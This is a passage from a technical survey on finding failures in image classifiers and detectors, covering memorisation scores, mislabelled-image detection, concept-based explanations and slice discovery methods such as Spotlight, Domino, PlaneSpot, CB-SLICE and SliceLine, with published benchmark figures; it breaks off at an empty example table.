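| Grey blur | 8% | 3% | 0.05 |

The networks recognise the bobsled on the track from other pictures of bobsleds. They get the museum bobsled right mostly because they have seen that picture in training. The tractor scores even higher because nothing in the other training pictures links tractors to the bobsled label, so the networks can give this answer only by memorising it. The blur scores low because the networks fail on it whether or not they have trained on it. Such failures are uncommon, as standard training usually reaches an accuracy of 95 to 100% on the training pictures.

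About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures scored 0.3 or more. Feldman and Zhang looked at pictures with high scores and found a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

Memorisation also makes distances harder to interpret. Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all the pictures in CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on random subsets. Just 38 pictures had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network each time. The fixed embedding had already placed the memorised pictures close to others with the same label. An evaluator who searches for odd training pictures by distance should therefore measure it with a network that was not trained on them.

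*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) objects that the score measures generalisation, meaning whether the network can work out a picture's label from the rest of the training set. Two similar pictures that are unlike everything else will both score low even if the network has memorised them, because it could have worked out each one's label from the other. An evaluator can still use the score to measure how much support a label has from other pictures, but two near-identical photographs with the same wrong label could both score low and be missed.

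Another obstacle is that the score takes a lot of computation. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), which applies it to vision models in scientific fields, measures only the hardest 5% of the training pictures and assumes that the rest matter little for its comparison. Feldman and Zhang's figure for ImageNet suggests that such a small sample can miss many memorised pictures in a varied dataset.

### The long-tail account

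Feldman had earlier proposed a theory of why networks memorise. Suppose a class has a long-tailed distribution, with a few common groups of similar pictures and many rare ones. Many of the rare groups will have only one picture in the training set, such as our museum bobsled. If the test set contains another bobsled hanging from a ceiling, a network that memorised the first has a better chance of recognising the second. The training algorithm cannot distinguish this useful picture from the mislabelled tractor, because both are unlike the other bobsleds, so the network has to memorise both to benefit from the useful one.

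To test the theory, Feldman and Zhang measured the influence of each training picture on each test picture. They used the same subtraction as before, but counted correct answers on the test picture. If networks trained with the museum bobsled recognise a certain test picture 60% of the time, and networks trained without it 35% of the time, the influence is 0.25. In ImageNet they found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training picture had an influence of at least 0.15 on a test picture of the same class. The pairs involved 1,462 test pictures, about 3% of the test set, and 1,298 of these were each paired with only one training picture.

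An experiment on CIFAR-100 gave stronger evidence. When the researchers deleted the training pictures that belonged to such pairs, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of that loss came from the 888 test pictures in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, so the deleted pictures had helped the model classify their counterparts and almost nothing else.

Some of the pairs reflect flaws in the data. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session. But more than 80% of the influences were lower than that, and most of those pairs showed similar objects in unrelated photographs. A small experiment in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) also fits the theory. Among the examples of a digit that was rare in the training data, the ten most memorised each appeared exactly once.

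If the account is right, training on one similar picture may be enough to fix a failure on a rare picture, but it will help with few others. Feldman and Zhang add that methods which limit memorisation, such as compressing a model, are likely to do the most harm on under-represented groups.

### Rare or mislabelled?

Rare and mislabelled pictures both tend to have a high loss, and networks tend to learn both late, but they need opposite treatment. According to earlier work summarised in *APEX* (2026), more data reduces a model's uncertainty about a picture that is atypical but valid, but not the uncertainty that comes from noise. For example, more pictures of hanging bobsleds would help a model with the museum picture, but more pictures of tractors would not make "bobsled" the right label for a tractor.

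Maini and colleagues found a way to separate the two by measuring when a network forgets each picture. They split the training set into halves A and B, trained a network on A until it reproduced every label, including the wrong ones, and then continued training on B alone. For each picture in A, they recorded the second-split forgetting time, which is the epoch after which the network never gave that picture's label again.

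Half B contains plenty of correctly labelled tractors, which quickly pull the network's answer for the mislabelled one back to "tractor". It contains few or no hanging bobsleds, so little in B changes the answer for the museum picture, and the network forgets it only slowly. The third kind of difficult picture in the study is complex. Such pictures belong to well-represented groups that are hard to learn, and since B has many of them too, the network keeps getting them right. In simulated data, the four kinds behaved as follows:

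| Kind of picture | Learning on A | Forgetting on B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Early | Rare |
| Complex | Late | None |
| Rare | Late | Slow |
| Mislabelled | Late | Fast |

On real pictures, the separation was good but incomplete. Maini and colleagues gave a random wrong label to 10% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, and measured how often a mislabelled picture ranked as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one. The rate was 94% for forgetting time, 74% for learning time and 58% for the number of forgetting events, which is barely better than guessing. But the network's confidence in the label, added up over the first round of training, did just as well as forgetting time, at 95%. On CIFAR-100, the number of epochs in which the network got the picture right did better than forgetting time, at 90% against 87%. Combining learning and forgetting time gave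 the best result on both datasets, 96% on CIFAR-10 and 93% on CIFAR-100.

The clearer advantage of forgetting time was that it mostly didn't single out rare or valuable pictures. In one experiment, the researchers gave CIFAR-100's subclasses between 32 and 500 pictures each. Learning time depended strongly on the size of the subclass, while forgetting time hardly did. Deleting the pictures that the network learned last reduced accuracy more than random deletion, so those pictures were valuable. Deleting the ones it forgot first reduced accuracy less than random deletion, and improved it when the data contained wrong labels.

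The random wrong labels made the task easier than it often is in practice. As Seedat and colleagues note, real mistakes often depend on the class or the picture. If annotators make the same mistake throughout, half B will contain it too, and training on half B will reinforce it. Forgetting time would probably not have exposed ImageNet's "black-footed ferrets", for example, since almost all the pictures with that label show domestic ferrets.

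A network can also quickly forget pictures that are correctly labelled. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, the pictures it forgot first included planes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. The network had apparently relied on the background, and training on half B reinforced the link between green and horses. A quickly forgotten picture is worth a second look, but the cause may be a shortcut rather than a wrong label. The method also depends on the size of the training steps on B, because with very small steps the network forgets nothing.

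*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell difficult images from mislabelled ones. It starts from entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. In one example, the entropy for a correctly labelled mole and for a mole mislabelled "melanoma" develops almost identically during training, but the two images differ in whether the model's prediction agrees with the label. The method therefore adds up the entropy across epochs, counting it as positive when the prediction agrees with the label and negative when it does not. A difficult image with a correct label typically starts with negative values and later gains positive ones, while a mislabelled image stays negative.

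The method sets its threshold by moving a random sample of pictures into an invented class and averaging the scores of these known errors. The table compares the method with the best of ten others, including confident learning. F1 combines the share of flagged pictures that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled pictures that the method finds.

| Pictures | Wrong labels | F1, signed entropy | F1, best other method |
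|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 10%, swapped with similar classes | 48% | 43% |
| Retinas | 10%, swapped with similar classes | 47% | 43% |
| Prostate tissue | 10%, swapped with similar classes | 73% | 61% |
| Chest X-rays | From automatic reading of reports | 84% | 80% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100N) | From human annotators | 81% | 79% |

F1 tends to rise when errors are more common, so the rows are not directly comparable. For the skin lesions, it reached 80% when half of the labels were wrong, but only 48% when a more realistic 10% were wrong. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 48% means that more than half of the flagged pictures have correct labels. Deleting flagged pictures automatically would therefore remove many valid ones, so someone who can recognise a melanoma still has to check them.

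### Describing a decision by its concepts

The scores so far show how unusual a picture is to a model, but not in what respect. Dreyer and colleagues' method, prototypical concept-based explanations, describes each decision by the features the model used for it. It treats each unit in one of the network's layers as a concept. Some units respond to something a person can name, such as feathers or water. The method works backwards from the output and divides the predicted class's score among the units in proportion to their contributions. This gives each decision a list of percentages, such as a large share for feathers and a small one for water.

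The method then collects these lists for all training pictures of a class and groups them into clusters by fitting a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, a typical way of recognising the class. Flamingos, for instance, have one prototype for birds standing in water. For a new picture, the method calculates how likely its list is under the clusters of the predicted class and flags the picture if the likelihood is low. Subtracting the nearest prototype from the picture's list shows which concepts the model used more or less than usual.

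One image flagged as an outlier showed an ostrich behind a fence. The VGG-16 network classified it correctly, but the fence contributed a lot to the decision, and the image lacked the head-shape concepts that are important in the nearest prototype. An outlier is therefore not always a failure, although the model got this one right partly for a bad reason.

A typical decision can also rest on a poor cue. White wolves behind fences are common enough in ImageNet to form their own prototype, so the method would treat a fence as normal for a wolf. In the class "carton", the prototype's most characteristic concept was a watermark in Chinese. Pictures of cats sitting in cartons first appeared as a cluster of outliers, but got their own prototype when the researchers allowed more clusters. Whether a picture counts as an outlier therefore depends partly on the number of clusters allowed.

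Dreyer and colleagues also tested how well low likelihood identifies pictures of the wrong species, for example one cat species among others. Averaged over layers, the wrong-species picture had a lower likelihood than a picture of the right species in 71 to 83% of comparisons, depending on the network. The networks were older, and the clusters become unstable when a class has few pictures. The method is more useful for explaining why a picture is unusual than for deciding whether it is.

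### Odd pictures with a common factor

A picture of a boat half hidden by a pier and one of a snake under leaves both have something blocking the view of the object. They look unrelated because they belong to different classes and share no colours or shapes. *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) reveals such connections through people's descriptions of how each of ImageNet's validation images departs from the typical.

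Annotators saw each image next to three prototypical images of its class, the ones that ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. They ticked which of 16 factors set the image apart, such as pose, background, lighting or an object in the way, and described the difference in words. They ticked pose and background for about 80% of the images, so the researchers used the written descriptions to pick one main factor per image.

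They then divided a model's error rate on the images with a given main factor by its error rate on all images. A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. For a vision transformer with an accuracy of 84%, the ratio was slightly above 2 for unusual texture, for objects blocking the view and for unusual subcategories such as a rare breed. The model got about a third of these images wrong, compared with 16% overall. It was relatively robust to pose. Unusual poses are common among the model's successes too, so the pose may not explain a failure on a cow in a strange pose.

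Youbi Idrissi and colleagues examined 2,200 models and found much the same weaknesses in all kinds. Labeling errors may partly explain this, because ImageNet's original labels were also least accurate for the factors on which the models did worst. Each image had only one annotator, and finding the same factor in several failures does not show that the factor caused them. The blocked boat and the blocked snake are a reason to test models on new, reliably labeled images of blocked objects.

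### The limits of one picture

A single failure does not give an error rate or show which property of the picture marks a weak slice. Suppose a detector misses 10% of all pedestrians and would miss 30% of those in a weak slice. It misses a woman, and the evaluator lists 20 properties of the picture, such as her umbrella, the rain, the dusk and her hidden legs. The evaluator believes that exactly one of them marks a weak slice and, before the miss, gives each a 5% chance. The miss does not change these chances, because the picture has all 20 properties and the detector would have a 30% chance of missing her whichever one marks the slice. To separate the properties, the evaluator needs pictures that have some of them and lack others, including pictures in which the detector finds the pedestrian.

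## Grouping failures by visual similarity

Test sets rarely have labels for properties such as umbrellas, dusk or hidden legs, so one family of slice discovery methods groups images by their embeddings instead. A region of the embedding space with many failures may reveal a weakness that nobody thought to look for.

### The slice discovery problem

A slice discovery method takes a trained model and a set of labelled test images, and returns a list of image groups, usually with the most suspicious first. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, gave the task a formal definition. They assume that the data contains a number of slices, which may overlap, and that each slice captures a concept familiar to an expert in the field. The model has a weakness on a slice if

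accuracy on the slice < accuracy on all other images − ε

where ε is a margin that depends on the application. In their own experiments it was ten percentage points. The method receives the model and the labelled images but no information about the slices. It succeeds if, for every weak slice, it returns at least one group for which

P(image belongs to the slice | image belongs to the group) > β

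where β is a threshold such as 0.8.

This condition measures only how pure a group is. Suppose the weak slice is "pedestrians under umbrellas" and a method returns ten pictures of children under umbrellas. The group is 100% pure, but an evaluator may well conclude that the detector has trouble with children. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson et al., 2022) therefore also requires that the returned groups together cover most of the slice.

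Checking either condition requires knowing the weak slices in advance, so researchers test the methods on models in which they have planted weaknesses. An evaluator who runs a method on a real model gets a list of groups, with no guarantee that any of them is a weakness.

### Spotlight: one region of high loss

One approach, which d’Eon, d’Eon and colleagues (2022) presented in *The Spotlight*, is to look for a single region in which the model does badly. It uses the model's own embedding, taken from the last layer before the output. A spotlight is a ball in this space with a movable centre and an adjustable radius. An image at distance d from the centre gets the weight

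k = max(1 − τd², 0)

where a larger τ makes the ball smaller. An optimiser then adjusts the centre and τ to make the weighted average loss as high as possible. Without a further rule, the ball would shrink onto the one image with the highest loss, so the total weight must stay above a minimum size. In this invented example, τ is 0.25 and the minimum size is 2:

| Image | Squared distance from centre | Weight | Loss | Loss in the next search |
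|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.75 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The total weight is 2.25 and the weighted average loss is about 2.1. Image D has the highest loss, but no other images are near it, so a spotlight on D would have a total weight of only 1. To find further weaknesses, the method lowers the loss of each image in proportion to its weight, as in the last column, and searches again.

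The minimum spotlight size determines what the method can find. When d'Eon and colleagues set it to about 0.1% of the dataset, the spotlights were too selective to show a shared trait. At about 10%, the spotlights included too many images on which the model did well. The researchers chose 2% for image models.

"The Spotlight: A General Method for Discovering Systematic Errors in Deep Learning Models" tests its method on a network trained to classify faces by gender. It compares the groups of failures the method finds, called spotlights, with the images that have the highest losses. The spotlights showed faces in profile, Asian children, and faces in shadow or partly covered, while the highest-loss images were a jumble of blurred, dark and badly framed pictures. On ImageNet, one spotlight contained animals hidden among green plants. The images with the highest losses often had surprising labels,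 such as "pizza" for a squirrel in a tree holding a slice.

Searching for a region rather than for individual images therefore filters out many isolated oddities and label errors, but not label errors that lie close together. In one experiment, d'Eon and colleagues took 3,000 ImageNet images and gave random labels to all 50 images of one kind, such as a dog breed. Over 600 runs, the spotlights typically recovered these images with an F1 score of about 0.7, even though the errors were in the labels and not the model.

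### Domino: clusters that share an error

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, divides the whole test set into groups at once. It first computes a CLIP embedding for every image, then fits a mixture model. This is a statistical model which assumes that each image comes from one of several hidden groups. Each group has a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings, a distribution of labels and a distribution of the tested model's predictions. The fitting procedure looks for the groups that make the data most probable, by maximising

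Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(group j) · P(embeddingᵢ | j) · P(labelᵢ | j)^γ · P(predictionᵢ | j)^γ

The outer sum runs over images and the inner sum over groups. The algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each image is to belong to each group and recalculating the groups' centres and distributions from those estimates.

The exponent γ sets the balance between appearance and error. When γ is zero, labels and predictions have no effect, and images of bobsleds on ice tracks form one group whether or not the classifier recognises them. When γ is very large, all bobsleds mistaken for snowmobiles end up together, whatever the images look like. At a moderate value, Domino might form a group of museum bobsleds that the classifier mistakes for snowmobiles. Domino then describes each group by searching a long list of phrases for the one whose CLIP embedding fits the group best.

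Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and planted weak slices, most of which used images. The weaknesses came from kinds of picture that were rare in training, from spurious correlations, or from wrong labels concentrated in one kind of picture. Domino found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%.

For spurious correlations in everyday photographs, sorting the images by label and prediction, without looking at their content, worked better than clustering. This makes sense when one shortcut causes most of the errors, because most of the misclassified images then lack the same cue and no clustering is needed to isolate them.

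### PlaneSpot: a map of one class

Plumb and colleagues built PlaneSpot on the idea that clustering is easier in fewer dimensions. It works on one class at a time and goes through these steps:

1. Take the tested model's own embedding of each image in the class, which typically has hundreds of dimensions.
2. Compress it to two dimensions with scvis, a program originally made for identifying cell types, which tries to keep neighbouring points together.
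3. Add the model's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate, with a small weight.
4. Cluster the points with a mixture model. A statistical criterion chooses the number of clusters by rewarding a close fit and penalising each extra cluster.
5. Rank the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors.

The confidence coordinate matters a lot despite its small weight. In trials on 20 models, PlaneSpot found 57% of the planted weaknesses without it and 95% with it at a weight of 0.025.

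The ranking rule multiplies a cluster's error rate by its number of errors, so it favours large clusters with high error rates. A cluster of 40 images with 20 errors scores 0.5 × 20 = 10. A cluster of six images, all misclassified, scores 6, and a cluster of 400 with 40 errors scores 4. Someone who reviews only the top of the list may therefore see the cluster of 40 but miss the cluster of six, where the model fails on every image.

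### What an embedding shows and hides

All these methods can only separate images whose embeddings differ. The tested model's own embedding reflects what the model has learned to distinguish, which helps when the failure comes from a shortcut. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that Domino's precision on everyday photographs was nearly 15 percentage points lower with the trained classifiers' embeddings than with CLIP's. The gap was much smaller for spurious correlations, probably because a model that relies on a spurious cue such as grass must also represent it.

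The same property can hide a weakness. d'Eon and colleagues give the example of a classifier that uses the background to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its embedding would mostly describe the background, so a spotlight could hardly separate the kinds of bird. An evaluator would see that the model relies mainly on the background, but not which birds it confuses.

An outside embedding such as CLIP's does not depend on what the tested model has learned, but it can miss clear visual differences. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for pairs of images that look clearly different but have almost the same CLIP embedding. The pairs had a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, a network trained on images without text. If a model fails on one image in such a pair and succeeds on the other, Domino is unlikely to separate them by appearance.

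CLIP's embeddings also mostly describe the main object. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) wanted to find difficult surroundings, not difficult dog breeds, so they averaged the embeddings of each breed and subtracted this average from the embedding of every picture of that breed. The result should describe the setting. The breeds had formed clear clusters before the subtraction but were thoroughly mixed afterwards, and new clusters appeared for snow, grass, puppies and dogs lying on furniture.

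The clustering algorithm left 53% of the 887 test pictures unassigned, and judging by the reported accuracies, about half of the classifier's errors were among them. Of the clusters it did form, the classifier was least accurate on one of blurred pictures with cluttered backgrounds, at 71% compared with 90% overall. But that cluster contained only 14 pictures, so the finding is based on about four errors.

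When Alblas and colleagues applied the method to military vehicles, the clusters mostly followed the source of the pictures. One dataset consisted of crops from three videos, and one cluster matched the video with the lowest accuracy almost exactly. The classifier was right on only 44% of that cluster, so the weakness was real, but grouping the images by video file would have revealed it just as well. All the vehicles in a video share its weather, camera and scenery, and CLIP was probably trained on fewer images of tanks than of dogs.

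Adding information beyond the image can reveal a weakness. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) ran Domino's mixture model on chest X-rays, using embeddings of the image, the radiologist's report and the scan's metadata. They planted three weaknesses: medical devices such as tubes were correlated with the absence of a collapsed lung, side views of enlarged hearts were rare in training, and 30% of the abnormal frontal scans had wrong training labels. The table gives the average share of a group's ten most typical images that belonged to the planted slice, and its last row gives that slice's share of all misclassified images.

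| Embedding | Devices | Rare side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| No grouping | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Metadata works so well for side views because it records the direction of the scan. No embedding was best for all three weaknesses, so an evaluator who does not know the weakness cannot know which embedding to choose. For the wrong labels, grouping by image was no better than looking at all the errors together. The figures are also optimistic, because Liu and colleagues formed up to five groups in each run and reported the one that best matched the planted slice.

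Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *GH-ESD* that detector failures often depend on one object and its relation to others, such as a pedestrian half hidden by a car. This makes them harder to group by visual similarity, because the embedding of a whole street scene mostly describes the street. Some evaluators also mark a picture as failed if any box in it is wrong, so a picture with one missed pedestrian counts as a failure even if the detector found nine others. Clustering embeddings of individual objects avoids these problems, but may still not capture how the objects are arranged. On a test with 21 kinds of detection failure defined by experts, Zhang and colleagues reached a precision of 0.73 by starting from descriptions in words, compared with 0.63 for earlier methods.

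### Testing the methods on planted weaknesses

Most early evaluations planted one weakness per model. Plumb and colleagues wanted to know how the methods perform when a model has several, and whether they raise false alarms. Counting false alarms requires knowing every weakness a model has, so the researchers built SpotCheck, which generates simple artificial pictures. Each picture may contain squares, rectangles, circles and text, with varying colours, sizes, textures and backgrounds. A network has to detect whether a picture contains a square.

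The researchers defined each weakness by five to seven properties, for example "orange striped squares with text on a speckled background". They mislabelled all training pictures that fitted the definition but labelled the test pictures correctly. The resulting networks classified about 99% of pictures correctly outside the planted weaknesses and almost none within them. Each of the 100 networks had one, two or three weaknesses, and each method could return ten groups.

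The test covered Spotlight, Domino, PlaneSpot and Barlow, an older method that splits the images with a decision tree. A group counted as part of a weakness if at least 80% of the group's images belonged to that weakness. A method counted as finding the weakness if such groups together contained at least 80% of the weakness's images.

The researchers then repeated the experiment on COCO photographs, with tasks such as deciding whether a picture contains an animal. The planted weaknesses were either broad, such as "zebras", or narrow, such as "elephants with people". Because the task was harder, they lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50%.

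| Method | Weaknesses found, artificial pictures | False groups, artificial pictures | Weaknesses found, COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

Even the best method missed more than half of the planted weaknesses in photographs, although the criteria were looser and the networks' recall was at least 20 percentage points lower on images affected by a weakness than on other images. There is no false-alarm rate for the photographs because those networks probably also had weaknesses that nobody had planted.

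Spotlight did better than Domino on artificial pictures but worse on photographs, partly because of the embedding Domino uses. When Plumb and colleagues replaced CLIP's embedding in Domino with the network's own, Domino's share on the artificial pictures rose from 0.64 to 0.80. CLIP was trained on pictures from the web, which look more like COCO photographs than like striped squares.

Planting weaknesses with wrong labels is artificial, so real weaknesses may have different causes and look different in the embedding. But gentler ways of planting weaknesses mostly failed. With 30% wrong labels, only 5 of 50 networks learned all the intended weaknesses. Leaving the pictures out of training produced no weaknesses, because the networks handled the missing combinations anyway. These figures are from 2022 and are a better guide to how the methods compare than to how often they would succeed on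 a current model.

### Why weaknesses get merged or missed

All four methods found a smaller share of a network's weaknesses when it had more of them, often because they put several weaknesses into one group. Depending on the method, 33 to 57% of the images in missed weaknesses were in these merged groups.

The clustering, rather than the embedding, usually merged the weaknesses. Plumb and colleagues looked at PlaneSpot's maps for the ten networks with the most merging, and in eight of them they could easily see the weaknesses as separate patches. A likely cause is that these methods also use the model's errors to form groups. Two weaknesses of the class "square" have the same label, the same wrong answer and similarly low confidence, which makes the methods more likely to group them even if one involves circles and the other text.

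A group that merges different weaknesses is hard to interpret. If it contains pedestrians behind cars and pedestrians in heavy rain, a reader may see only "difficult street scenes" and miss that the two need different training images. Merging can also lead to an incomplete repair. According to earlier work that Plumb and colleagues cite, correcting a single weakness often makes a model worse on the others.

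Narrow weaknesses are harder to find because they contain fewer images. In SpotCheck, each additional property roughly halves the number of matching images, so a weakness with seven properties has about a quarter as many as one with five. Giving so few images their own cluster barely improves a mixture model's fit. Liu and colleagues found that clustering their X-rays also favored large clusters. With wrong labels and metadata alone, more than half of the runs produced no valid group, but results improved for every embedding when the planted slice grew from 20% to 30% of the test set.

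Unlike the other methods, Spotlight found narrow weaknesses about as well as broad ones, but this depended on its minimum size setting. Two settings gave the same average result while differing clearly in how well they found narrow and broad weaknesses, so there may be no single setting that suits a model with both.

Groups can also be too small. In a network trained on photographs, the weakness "ties without people" included a separate patch of cats wearing ties. A person who saw only that patch would describe the weakness too narrowly. Other weaknesses appeared on the map as a tiny cluster or as scattered points that no standard clustering algorithm would group together, so a rare systematic weakness on such a map looks the same as a few outliers.

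### Grouping by the model's own concepts

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid guessing what a region of an embedding means by using concept bottleneck models, which classify a picture in two stages. A first network estimates whether named concepts, such as "black bill" or "forest background", are present. A second part then chooses the class from these estimates alone. A failure must therefore come from a wrong estimate of a concept or from a wrong choice of class based on correct estimates.

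The method looks only at pictures the model got wrong and begins by selecting the concepts that matter most for those errors. For each picture and concept, it calculates

score = (1 − c) · D(concept absent) + c · D(concept present)

Here c is the probability the model gives to the concept, and D is how much the class prediction changes when the concept is manually set to absent or present. In their experiments, Konforti and colleagues kept the ten concepts with the highest average scores for each class.

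The method then clusters the failures by the model's estimates for these concepts, again with a mixture model. Two extra terms in its loss function favor groups whose pictures agree in both their true concepts and the model's estimates. To explain a group, the method again changes each concept by hand and measures how much this changes the picture's membership in the group. The explanation lists the concepts with the largest effect and whether the model estimated them correctly.

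An experiment with handwritten digits shows why this last detail is useful. The model was given two digits from 0 to 3 side by side and had to output their sum. In one group of failures, it misclassified a 3 on the right as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6. In another, it correctly classified both digits as 1 but still gave the wrong sum. In the training pictures, 90% of the pairs of ones were red, while the pairs in this group of failures were not. More varied threes might help with the first error, but the second calls for more pairs of ones in ordinary colours.

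The table compares CB-SLICE with Domino on concept models whose two parts were trained together. Precision is the share of planted-slice images among a group's ten most typical images, and purity is their share of the whole group.

| Dataset | Precision, CB-SLICE | Precision, Domino | Purity, CB-SLICE | Purity, Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
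| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Sums of digits | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The comparison favours CB-SLICE in two ways. First, the measure counts only the best-matching group for each planted slice, and CB-SLICE formed 8 to 15 groups while Domino formed 4 to 7. Second, CB-SLICE started from the failures, while Domino had to sort the whole validation set. In Waterbirds, this made high purity much easier for CB-SLICE to reach, because the two planted slices make up about 5% of the validation pictures but, judging by the reported accuracies, almost half of the failures.

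Spotlight scored 0.13 or less on all four datasets, which is hard to reconcile with its 0.79 in SpotCheck. Konforti and colleagues ran it with code from Domino's developers. d'Eon and colleagues had already objected that the results in the Domino paper did not match their experience, and they suspected that the optimiser's steps were too small.

The larger obstacle is the need for a concept model. Someone has to label the concepts, by hand or automatically, and a failure will be hard to explain if its cause is not among them. An evaluator who wants to examine an ordinary network must first build a concept model, which may fail on different pictures than the network does. The explanations are faithful to the concept model but may not apply to the network. For outdoor cats in MetaShift, the ordinary network was right 68% of the time and the jointly trained concept model only 38%. For indoor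 dogs, the figures were 76% and 42%.

### Ranking groups above noise

Some groups of failures are noise, so Konforti and colleagues rank them by a score for how informative they are. It combines three quantities:

- *Agreement* is 1 if the model gives the same wrong answer for every picture in the group, and 0 if its wrong answers are spread evenly over all classes. It equals 1 − H/log L, where H is the entropy of the wrong answers and L the number of classes.
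- *Compactness* measures how similar the pictures' concept estimates are to the group's centre, on a scale from −1 to 1.
- *The size penalty* is 1 − e^(−N/τ), where N is the number of failures in the group, weighted by how clearly each belongs to it. The user chooses τ.

The score is then

size penalty × ½ × (agreement + (1 + compactness)/2)

It ranges from 0 to 1. In this invented example, τ is 20:

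| Group | Failures | Agreement | Compactness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians under umbrellas | 40 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| Miscellaneous errors | 40 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| Wheelchair users | 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.17 |

The idea behind the score is sound, since failures with a common cause should tend to look alike and produce the same wrong answer. But agreement on the wrong answer is weak evidence of a common cause when there are only two classes, as in three of the four datasets. A misclassified landbird can only be labeled a waterbird, so any group of misclassified landbirds has perfect agreement, whatever caused the errors.

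The score also ignores the pictures that the model got right, so a high score does not mean that the model fails more often on that group. If most dogs in a test set stand on grass, the model's failures on those pictures can form a large, compact group with a high score even if it fails on them at its average rate. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out that even when a method includes successes, the error rate in a group it returns can differ from the error rate across all pictures of that kind.

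The size penalty pushes rare weaknesses down the list. In the example, the four wheelchair users rank below the miscellaneous errors, although their failures are as consistent as those under umbrellas. If the same model were run on a test set ten times as large, the order would reverse, because the wheelchair group would have about 40 failures and a score of 0.82, while the miscellaneous group would only rise to 0.45. The published results provide little evidence about this risk, because each planted slice in Waterbirds, MetaShift and the sums of digits contained roughly 16 to 31 failures, more than the wheelchair group's four.

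Any large set of errors contains a few that resemble each other by accident, so removing the penalty would not solve the problem. Four similar failures are too few to establish a weakness, but they are a good reason to collect more pictures of wheelchair users. An evaluator can therefore keep a second list of small, compact groups, ranked by how much harm such failures would do, and collect new test pictures for those at the top.

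## Searching for failures along named conditions

An evaluator can choose a list of attributes, such as weather, lighting and clothing colour, and tag every test image with its value for each one. An algorithm then searches for combinations of tags, such as "rain, dark clothing", on which the model fails unusually often. The tags describe each group from the start, whereas clustering methods form groups first and leave the evaluator to work out what the images in each group have in common.

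### Conditions from a system's specification

Safety engineers often have a list of attributes already. The developers of a self-driving car must write down its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which they intend it to drive safely. According to *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026), engineers derive design requirements and test scenarios from the ODD. The international standard ISO 34503 sorts its conditions into fixed ones such as road type, temporary ones such as weather, and moving objects such as pedestrians. Outside its ODD, the car should refuse to drive itself or quickly bring itself to a safe state. Many markets, including Germany, legally require compliance with the ODD.

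Gannamaneni and colleagues give two reasons for searching along these conditions. The slices are relevant because safety experts have already decided that the conditions matter, and developers can act on a slice such as "pedestrians in dark clothing" because they know which images to collect. The search also gives an error rate for each condition in which the model does well. A safety argument must include those rates too, and a list of weak clusters does not contain them.

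But most image collections have no such tags, and tagging them by hand is expensive. Ünal and colleagues tested whether vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 could do the tagging without extra training. They collected ten pictures for each of 232 road conditions, from lane markings to kinds of hail. The models did best when the instructions defined each condition, asked for step-by-step reasoning and split the task among five imaginary experts, such as one for signs and one for weather. But each picture is labeled only with its main condition, so the test measures how often a model finds a condition that is present, not how often it reports one that is absent. False reports matter a great deal in a search for weak slices because they add images to a slice that don't show its condition.

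### SliceLine's score

The number of combinations grows quickly. Thirty attributes with four values each give 120 single conditions, 6,960 pairs and 259,840 triples. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, presented an algorithm that searches such combinations in large tables, such as census records. It gives each slice a score:

score = α · (slice error / average error − 1) − (1 − α) · (n / slice size − 1)

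Here n is the number of images in the test set, "slice error" is the model's error rate on the slice, and "average error" is its error rate on the whole set. The first part rewards a high error rate and the second penalises small slices. The weight α sets the balance, and most of the experiments used 0.95. SliceLine also ignores slices with fewer than 32 images or less than 1% of the data, whichever limit is higher. In this invented example, a detector misses 1,000 of 10,000 pedestrians:

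| Slice | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
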